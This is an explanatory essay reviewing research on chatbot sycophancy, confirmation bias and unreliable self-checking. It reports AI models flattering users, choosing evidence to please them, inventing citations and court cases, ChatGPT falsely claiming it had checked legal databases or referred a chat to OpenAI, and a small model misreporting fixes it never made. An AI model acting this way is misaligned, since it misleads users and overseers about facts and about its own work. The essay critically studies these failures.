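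Users rarely know how often a chatbot selects evidence to please them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user began undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she stated an opinion and the chatbot gave her a piece of evidence. In some share of the rounds, it chose the evidence that best supported her opinion, inventing it if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted those in which she became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

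When the chatbot always flattered a user who thought it was impartial, she became confident in a false belief in half of the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it, because it could still mislead her by choosing which facts to present.

A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and who estimated from its replies how often it did, fared much better. When the chatbot flattered heavily, she typically learned to ignore it and stayed near 50%, as in the small example. But when it flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, she still became sure of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. True but selected facts misled her more often than invented ones, and the researchers suspect that she found the selection harder to notice. The users were all simulated and reasoned perfectly, so real people are unlikely to do better.

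### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a modified version of Wason's task. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed them another set of three numbers. After three rounds, the researchers compared each person's last answer with the real rule, that all three numbers had to be even.

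The chatbot came in five versions. The table shows the results for four of them, with the set that a participant who guessed "increases by 2" might see.

| How the chatbot chose the next set | Example | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from a fixed list of even numbers | Any even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
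| To fit the participant's guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing sets | Up to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell steeply, which suggests they had noticed their guess was wrong. With the default chatbot, 94% finished with a wrong rule, and confidence rose on average.

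The fifth version had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than the rate with the default chatbot. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have done more harm than the compliments.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Fitted sets raised confidence and contradictory sets lowered it, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference between those two groups in finding the rule, 8.4% against 14.1%, could easily be chance (p = 0.143), although the comparison was planned in advance. The gap in discovery between random sets and the default chatbot was much larger, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), and is unlikely to be chance even though the analysis was exploratory.

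Batista and Griffiths also say that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one that fitted its examples to the guess. But when comparing how often participants found the rule, they counted any difference within about 12 percentage points as equivalent, which is a generous margin for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%.

More people dropped out of the group with random sets, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group with fitted sets. Perhaps the random sets frustrated people and the most confused ones left. But the dropouts can't explain the main result on confidence. Even if everyone who left had kept the same confidence, the average fall with random sets would still have been about 48 points.

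The bigger problem is that a number game is a poor stand-in for judging a memo. Half the participants finished in under five and a half minutes, they earned $1.10, and nothing depended on the answer. The manager knows her business and can telephone a company that has tried the plan, but she also wants the plan to succeed, while participants had no reason to want a rule about even numbers to be true. Batista and Griffiths accept that the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about. The random sets were also ideal evidence, and no one can give the manager a comparable random sample of facts about the four-day week.

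A user might ask the chatbot to test her belief for her, but chatbots also tend to look for confirmation. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a version of Wason's game, with up to 45 tests each. All of them proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it, and the models that did so most tended to find the rule least often. Without help, their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Instructions to consider opposites or to track two rules at once raised the average from 42% to 56% among the models that reason at length before answering. The most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now old, so current models may test their guesses better.

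### Narrow questions

A user can slant the evidence a chatbot gives her by how she words her question, even if she doesn't say what she believes. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this effect with almost 10,000 people. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, as "caffeine health risks" does. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

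The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, and excluding that 8% hardly changed the result, so most people who slant a search apparently don't mean to.

To test whether wording matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After searching on Google, the two groups held different beliefs on all six topics. In a follow-up, people who read identical results but thought they came from different searches did not differ in their beliefs. This suggests that the search results, not the wording itself, had changed people's minds. The searches also affected behaviour. Of the Dutch students assigned to search for the benefits of caffeine, 52% chose a caffeinated energy drink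 to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Chatbot answers had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed each of 774 people a ChatGPT 3.5 reply to one of two opposite queries. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, a medium-sized difference. For nuclear energy, Google results had produced a gap almost three times as large. The chatbot's replies mentioned the opposing view, which may have narrowed the gap but did not close it. Participants only read replies to queries they had not written, and the model is several generations old.

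Slanted prompts still affect the answers of later models. *Confirming Our Biases* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 160 prompts. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that gravity does or does not make objects fall, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The models shifted their answers to fit the prompt, even on factual topics. However, half of the prompts also included an instruction to give reasons for or against the user's view, so shifts on those prompts may only show that the models followed instructions.

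Users don't always ask slanted questions. Most of the search terms in Leung and Urminsky's first study were neutral. Conference talk notes on snurb.info describe people who watched a one-sided video supporting nuclear power and then questioned ChatGPT about it. More than half of their prompts were neutral, because they expected the chatbot to agree with them and wanted to avoid that. The manager did not take this precaution when she wrote her request.

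Leung and Urminsky tried to get people to correct for their own narrow searches, with little success. In a study of 130 people, half made a second search about caffeine, but their final beliefs followed their original ones at least as closely as they did for people who searched once. In another study, people considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. Doing this before searching reduced the gap between the two groups by about half, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

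Changing what people saw had more effect. The researchers built a search engine that sometimes replaced the results for users' own terms with a broader set, without telling them. They also built two versions of a chatbot, one that gave the most relevant answer to a query and one that gave a balanced answer of the same length. Among 793 people who asked how age affects mental abilities, those who used the balanced version ended up with a more positive view, averaging 3.98 against 3.40 for the other group. They found its answers just as useful and relevant as the other group found theirs.

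Broader answers changed people's beliefs in these studies, but the studies did not compare those beliefs with a correct answer, so they do not show that the beliefs became more accurate. Breadth also helps little with a question that has a single answer, such as when the Eiffel Tower opens, and it can expose people to misinformation that a narrow search would not have returned.

### Reading an answer that agrees

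Leung and Urminsky conclude that, on the topics they studied, people's tendency to dismiss information that contradicts them did not cancel out the benefit of broader answers. They expect this tendency to be a greater obstacle on politically divisive questions, where people have more reason to resist.

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* describes a 2025 experiment in which 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative read six chatbot replies on subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The researchers had told ChatGPT to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and to include either three citations or none. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust in the chatbot's reliability and competence was about 0.55 points higher when a reply matched their views than when it challenged them. Their trust in its moral qualities, such as honesty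 and good intentions, was 0.97 points higher.

Citations had no significant effect, whether or not the reply agreed with the reader. Participants trusted moderate replies about as much as agreeable ones, so a chatbot did not have to take the reader's side to seem competent. The study was small, showed participants only screenshots, and did not measure whether the replies were accurate. A reader might also have good reasons to distrust a reply she believes is wrong.

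Citations can matter a good deal for other kinds of question. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let people ask a commercial chatbot questions and added zero, one or five citations to its answers. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were chosen at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so some may have done so because they were already suspicious. The manager's five citations could likewise have reassured her even if none were relevant to her plan.

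Agreeing with the reader may help bad answers most. *Improving Quality or Catering to Users* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2025) varied both the quality of an answer and whether it matched what the reader expected. A match raised trust when the answer was poor and lowered it when the answer was good. Perhaps readers of good answers hoped to learn something new and were disappointed when the answer only confirmed their expectations. A match also made the answer easier to process. If the finding applies to memos, the manager's memo was the kind that gains trust by agreeing with its reader, because it was weak and said what she hoped to hear.

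Guidance on writing prompts has not yet been shown to solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) studied people weighing pieces of information, and varied whether they worked with an AI system and whether they had help with their prompts. In the preliminary results, people's beliefs remained strongly biased, and neither the AI nor the guidance made a significant difference. The AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information, so participants may have had useful help available without changing their minds. These results cannot rule out a modest benefit.

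Researching an answer online can make it more convincing even when it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. By contrast, people in Ding and colleagues' study who checked citations became less trusting. This may be because opening a citation can show that it is unrelated to the claim, whereas searching for the claim tends to turn up pages that repeat it.

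## How agreement and praise raise a user's ratings

The manager's memo presented her plan as sound and its problems as minor. She was pleased to read this, and her checklist had no step for separating that pleasure from her opinion of the memo. In several large experiments, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side, even when most outsiders thought those people were in the wrong.

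### What agreement adds to a score

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. *Science* published the paper in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the experiments the previous October in a preprint with the same title.

The first two experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum but in the right according to GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined being one of these writers and read either GPT-4o's original reply, which took their side, or a version in the same style with the opposite verdict. The second, with 801 people, also varied whether participants thought a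 person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

When the chatbot took their side, participants rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher in the first and third experiments and about 15% higher in the second. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live conversations, rated quality rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That could easily decide which of two decent answers a user prefers, though it won't make a terrible answer look good.

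The replies had a larger effect on what people thought of themselves. In the first experiment, participants who read the agreeing reply rated themselves 62% more "in the right" than those who read the critical one. In the live conversations, the difference was 25%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

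Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and others described the critical one this way about as often. Participants apparently mistook the chatbot's agreement for an impartial assessment that happened to favour them.

That mistake starts from a sensible inference. Suppose a user thinks her view has a probability p of being correct, that only two answers are possible, and that a chatbot works out its answer independently and is right with probability a. Then

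P(the chatbot agrees with her) = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

If a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, she should expect a good chatbot that is right 90% of the time to agree with her 74% of the time. She should expect a poor one that is right 60% of the time to agree 56% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds that the chatbot is good by 0.74/0.56, or about 1.3, which gives her reason to think better of it.

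But the manager told the chatbot her view before it answered. If a poor chatbot simply agrees with everyone, it will agree with her 100% of the time, compared with 74% for a good one. The ratio becomes 0.74/1, so agreement is slight evidence that the chatbot is a poor one. Her feeling that it understands the subject is the same whether or not she told it her view first.

The live conversations are weaker evidence than the imagined quarrels. Nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot blamed every participant, so some of those who gave it lower ratings may have been justified. None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, because participants often saw replies intended as neutral as approving. The results therefore show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but they don't show how either compares with a balanced answer.

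Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, some instructed to validate their views and others to challenge them. Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbots, and their views were more extreme and more certain after talking to them. The challenging chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. The validating chatbots also made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A manager who feels cleverer after using a chatbot may see less need to ask a colleague to check its work.

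Participants thought the challenging chatbots were highly biased and the validating ones unbiased. They were right about the challenging chatbots, which had instructions to question whatever a participant believed. But a validating chatbot that supports gun control with one user and opposes it with the next is just as biased. Each user sees only her own conversation, so she can't compare it with the other.

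### Flattery without compliments

The manager had asked the chatbot to avoid flattery, and the memo did not compliment her. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests why this did not protect her. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the experiment involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some chatbots gave participants facts that supported their side of the issue, and others validated them without giving facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Batista and Griffiths likewise found that the chatbot's choice of examples mattered more than its compliments.

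An instruction against flattery can remove the flattering tone that users enjoy without correcting the overly favourable judgement that misleads them. The manager's memo, for example, was dry in tone, but its assessment of her plan was as favourable as if it had called her a visionary.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment compared neutral, machine-like replies with replies that had the same content in the voice of a close friend. The tone made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but the reply's verdict made a large difference to both.

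A stronger instruction has a larger effect, but how much larger depends on what the user has said. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to put accuracy before agreement and to judge claims on their merits. They then asked it for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, both with and without a comment from the user. If the comment had no influence, the feedback given with it should have been more positive than the feedback given without it about half the time, excluding ties.

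When the user said "I really like" the work, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of comparisons without the instruction and 65.2% with it, so the instruction removed about two-thirds of the effect. When the user said "I really dislike" the work, the feedback was less positive in 97.8% of comparisons without the instruction and 92.9% with it. The instruction made the chatbot much less likely to echo the user's praise but only slightly less likely to echo her criticism. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the feedback, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

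*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who believed that telling a chatbot "don't do X" backfires by drawing its attention to X. The user recommended giving it a list of acceptable opening phrases instead. That may well get rid of "What a brilliant question!", but the chatbot can still be too favourable in the judgement that follows.

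Instructions about the judgement itself may work better. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Delusions are an extreme case, though, and may be easier for a chatbot to recognise than an ordinary flaw in a business plan, such as having nobody to answer the phone on Fridays.

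### An accurate chatbot that people liked less

In a November 2026 study, Naveed and Fain compare how a chatbot performs on tests of accuracy and sycophancy with how people rate it. They used system prompts, which are standing instructions that the user doesn't see, to make four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had the instruction described above and was also told to remain respectful and to change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason. The soft-sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and raised concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy and gave in when the user objected. The baseline had no special instructions.

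| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure | Accepted the user's framing | Took both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences between versions are meaningful. On difficult questions with no hint of what the user thought, all four versions did about equally well, which suggests the instructions had not changed what the model knew. In the second test, a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, and the hard-sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers, most of them within the first two turns. For the last column, the researchers described the same quarrel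 from each side in turn and counted how often the chatbot told both people they were not at fault.

Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people and assigned each person one version. Participants discussed three proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day work week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. For respect, the objective version averaged 3.66 and the hard-sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. After statistical adjustment, the objective version was 0.7 to 0.8 points behind each of the others on respect and at least about half a point behind them on satisfaction. On trust, it was about half a point behind the baseline.

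Participants rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the baseline on all three measures, probably because the baseline was already very agreeable. On one set of questions, the baseline matched the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. A chatbot on its default settings may therefore already get most of the increase in ratings that flattery can produce.

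The versions also had less influence on people's opinions than the ratings might suggest. Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, and this share hardly differed between versions. Their confidence rose on average with every version, but it fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. The test across all four versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), so the finding needs to be replicated. If the difference is real, it may be the most useful thing the objective version did, since overconfident people ought to lose some confidence.

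A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic version. But another model, applying the standards of an English-language examination, rated the final emails about equally good. The adjusted scores differed from the baseline by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence intervals allow for a difference of up to about 0.2. Polite complaints are easy to write, so frank criticism could improve them little. Honest feedback would have more room to help with a plan that had a serious flaw.

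The study doesn't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy using factual questions, but they measured satisfaction using policy discussions, which often had no correct answer. They also did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. A more tactful chatbot might have been both accurate and popular. Whether people disliked the disagreement or its tone, a high rating is still a poor sign of accuracy for the manager.

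### When flattery becomes too obvious

More agreement does not always earn a higher rating. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) asked 1,003 people to read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply. The replies had five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies were polite and supportive up to a point, sycophantic replies sided with the user and praised her, and hyper-sycophantic replies glorified her.

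Readers rated neutral or affirmative replies higher for trust and competence than critical ones, but these ratings fell for the two most flattering levels. The drop was clearest for conflicts at work. Readers also found affirmative replies the warmest in most cases, although in quarrels about personal relationships they found the most extravagant replies warmer than the sycophantic ones.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the sycophantic reply. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, and Yu and Rau also found that critical replies did worse than mildly supportive ones. The two studies also used different kinds of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments, GPT-4o's ordinary replies gave reasons for siding with the user. Yu and Rau had a model write replies to fit a definition, which at the top level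 required effusive and deferential language. Readers seem to give lower ratings to obvious flattery, but Cheng and colleagues' evidence suggests they give higher ratings to a calm, well-argued reply that sides with them undeservedly.

Reports from users also suggest that people can recognise flattery by its tone. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025, and studied those about sycophancy. Users often recognised it by stock praise such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" at the start of an answer. Some found this merely tiresome and learned to skip to the content.

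Others tested the chatbot with something they already knew. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed business ideas with deliberate flaws, and ChatGPT supported them all. Other users asked the same question in different ways, or gave the same prompt to another chatbot and compared the replies. Another stopped trusting ChatGPT's assessments because it conceded every time the user challenged it, even when the user knew the challenge was wrong.

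These users show that people can detect sycophancy, but not how often they do, because people who never notice flattery don't post complaints about it. Some of those who did notice had been fooled for a long time. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, then concluded that this confidence came from flattery and gave the project up. Comparing versions from memory is also unreliable. One person recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of a late-April update for being too agreeable. The user may have been thinking of an earlier release.

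If stock praise is the main warning sign, the manager's instruction to avoid flattery may have made matters worse by removing that sign. She would probably have been suspicious if the memo had called her plan inspired. No experiment described here tested whether sycophancy misleads people more easily when it comes without compliments, but the results on tone make this a reasonable worry.

### Enjoyment and learning

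People do not necessarily rate an agreeable chatbot higher on everything. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

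People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. People liked the default chatbot, enjoyed the conversation and engaged with the problem about as much as those who talked to the validating one.

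The rating therefore depends on the question. If the manager had asked herself how much she had learned from the memo, she might have given it two out of five, since it contained little about her plan that she did not already believe. When the question is "How good is this memo?", she can answer based on how much she enjoyed it. However, people can feel they have learned something when they have not, and a chatbot that invents objections could also produce long replies and a sense of effort.

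Some users have good reasons to want agreement. Noshin and colleagues roughly estimated, by counting words, that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about ChatGPT's validation and slightly fewer expressed serious concern. Several people credited it with helping them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people, also found that sycophantic AI gives immediate emotional support and boosts self-esteem, but that dealing with other people then felt harder and less rewarding over time. If a user wants comfort about her decision to stop speaking to her sister, she can fairly rate a comforting answer highly, but that rating doesn't measure whether her decision was right.

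Sycophantic advice does not always push people further in the direction they were leaning. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered them and gave more reasons for their initial preference than against it, but on average its advice moved their choices away from that preference. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not predicted this. One possible explanation is that participants had already thought of the supporting reasons, while the few opposing ones were new to them. Rathje and colleagues found the opposite for political views, so the effect on decisions may depend on how one-sided the facts are and how much the person already knows.

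### The GPT-4o update

The experiments help to explain the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew. OpenAI had launched it because early users liked it, even though some expert testers had doubts about how the model behaved. It is easy to prefer a clear numerical result to a vague worry, especially just before a launch. The users had been asked what they liked, and their ratings were probably a good measure of approval, but Naveed and Fain's results show how far approval can differ from accuracy.

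The chatbot was still sycophantic after the April update was withdrawn. Cheng and colleagues took the agreeing replies for their first two experiments from GPT-4o's November 2024 version, which predates the update. Without any instruction to flatter, that version had told all four posters that they were not in the wrong. People noticed how agreeable the April version was, but the November version was already agreeable enough to raise ratings and change people's view of a quarrel.

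### How sycophantic current chatbots are

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When given 2,000 posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice that forum users or professional columnists had already answered. The human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, but it covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. Typically fewer than a third of a model's replies did either, so the models openly endorsed the action in far fewer than 87% of all cases.

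Yu and Rau tested ten models from 2026. Each model wrote five replies to each of 20 real conflicts, and the same ten models rated how sycophantic all the replies seemed, using a six-item scale from 1 to 7. GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with averages above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 were in between. Replies about personal conflicts scored higher than replies about work.

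No people rated these replies. Earlier in the study, models ranked the five levels of flattery in the same order as human readers, but their scores did not exactly match the human ones. The scale also measures how a reply comes across. One item is whether the reply "aligned with my point of view," which is not a fault if the user is right. Another covers exaggerated praise, which the manager's memo did not contain, so a model could score well on this scale and still write a memo like hers.

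The feedback test is closer to her situation. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini gave more positive feedback in 79.5% of comparisons when the user said "I wrote" the work, even without saying whether she liked it. The manager had told the chatbot both that the plan was hers and that she was fond of it. Models released since these tests are not necessarily less flattering. In the retest of published findings on 20 models described earlier, the tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown stronger.

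## What happens when the chatbot is asked to check itself

After giving the memo full marks, the manager asked the chatbot whether the memo met all five of her instructions, and it said yes. She could also have asked whether the memo was true, or asked for a mark out of ten. The chatbot has different information to go on for each request.

A chatbot without a search tool can answer "is this true?" only from what it learned in training and the text of the conversation. It invented the study because its training made that author, journal and year a likely continuation of the memo. When the manager asks whether the study is real, the same training makes those details seem likely again. The conversation now also includes a memo that cites the study as fact, and "yes" is the reply that best fits that memo.

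"Did you follow my instructions?" is easier for the chatbot to check because the instructions and the memo are both in the conversation. The chatbot can compare them, but it can also answer with a confident "yes" without doing so. Some instructions also can't be checked from the conversation alone. For example, the chatbot can count five citations in the memo, but it can't confirm from the conversation that the five studies exist.

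When the manager asks the chatbot to "score this out of ten", she does not say what separates a six from an eight, so the chatbot has to supply the standard. It will probably use much the same idea of a good memo as when it wrote this one. That idea probably did not include cover for customers on the fifth day, since the memo does not mention it. The conversation also shows that the plan is hers and that she likes it, which may raise the score.

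When a chatbot approves its own answer, that is evidence the answer is sound only if the chatbot is more likely to approve sound answers than bad ones. The same condition applies to an item on a checklist.

### Two people who asked for confirmation

In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given him was real. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research the reply to Avianca's request to dismiss the suit, and the reply cited at least six decisions that no court had issued.

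Screenshots that Schwartz gave the court show how he checked one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT said the case was real. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said it had double-checked, and that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He asked whether the other cases were fake, and it replied that they were real too.

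The ChatGPT of early 2023 could not search either database, so it had not done the double-checking it described. Schwartz had also looked for the full *Varghese* decision himself and failed to find it, but he trusted ChatGPT's confirmation because, he told the court, he had never thought it could make up a case. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases either, and they correctly concluded that the cases did not exist. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the filing and their firm a total of $5,000.

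In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, the conversation convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript for *The New York Times* and reported in August that Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time.

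Brooks's 50 reassurances all came from one model in one conversation, so they may be much weaker evidence than 50 independent checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot calls 95% of real discoveries real, but also 70% of false ones. Fifty independent replies calling a discovery real would multiply the odds that it was real by (0.95/0.70)⁵⁰, or about four million, which would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 80%. But if the chatbot always repeats its first answer, the other 49 replies add nothing, and the odds are multiplied by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4.

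Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. But when the *Times* had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, both responded much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that starting a new conversation helped him at least as much as changing chatbots.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later studied the transcript too. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, it told him it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

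### When the user asks "are you sure?"

Neither man pressed ChatGPT very hard. A more sceptical user might express doubt to see whether the chatbot stands by its answer. How much she learns depends on how often it gives way when it was right and how often when it was wrong:

odds that the first answer was right, after it gives way = prior odds × P(gives way | right) / P(gives way | wrong)

The table applies this to three imaginary chatbots whose first answers are right 80% of the time.

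| Gives way when right | Gives way when wrong | Chance the first answer was right, if it gives way | Chance the first answer was right, if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 40% | 33% | 86% |

Asking a chatbot to check its answer helps only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Even then, an answer it keeps is only slightly more likely to be right than before. If it changes right and wrong answers equally often, or keeps both, its response doesn't help the user judge the answer. A user can't tell from one conversation which kind of chatbot she has. She would have to test it on questions whose answers she knows.

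Queen and Zou's retests showed that leading chatbots now give in much less when challenged on plain facts. They are more likely to give in to persistent argument, although Naveed and Fain's small model did so much less after they told it to put accuracy first.

TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes an informal test of GPT-6 by the presenter Mikah Sargent. GPT-6 correctly answered that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 51 is not a prime number. Sargent challenged each answer three times, ending with a frustrated demand that GPT-6 admit he was right, but it did not change either answer.

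Sargent then invented a quarrel in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work. GPT-6 blamed Alex, whichever of the two Sargent claimed to be. But when Sargent, posing as Alex, objected twice without offering any new facts, GPT-6 went from firmly blaming Alex to blaming Alex "only slightly". Sargent ran each test once, so it is unclear how typical these results are. If they are typical, asking "are you sure?" is least useful for judgements like the manager's, where a chatbot can soften its answer without reversing it.

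The same article covers a study from Texas A&M and the University of Cincinnati, in which another AI played a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. More chatbots had given in to the user by the later turns. According to the University of Cincinnati, AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

### Reports of work that was not done

A user can test a chatbot's claim to have followed instructions by counting. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) did this with a program that checked requirements such as length, number of items and forbidden words. In one experiment, the program marked what was wrong with 27 answers and gave the target values. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then had to correct only those faults and report on each one. It reported 25 items as fixed, but only 7 of them passed when the program checked again. In 13 of the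 27 cases, it wrote the report but left out the answer. In 9, it broke something that had been right.

Yuan also checked the models' unprompted claims about length. Of 233 answers, 29 included a character count or a claim that the answer met the required length. Twelve of these claims were true, 16 were false, and Yuan could not check the last one. One false claim was that an answer exceeded the required 501 characters, when it had 438. No answer included a warning that it was too short.

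The 25 "fixed" items are a small sample from one experiment with one model, and several came from the same answer, so they are not 25 independent tests. All the models were Qwen models or built on them, had at most 14 billion parameters and answered in Chinese. The leading chatbots are far more capable and could make false claims much less often.

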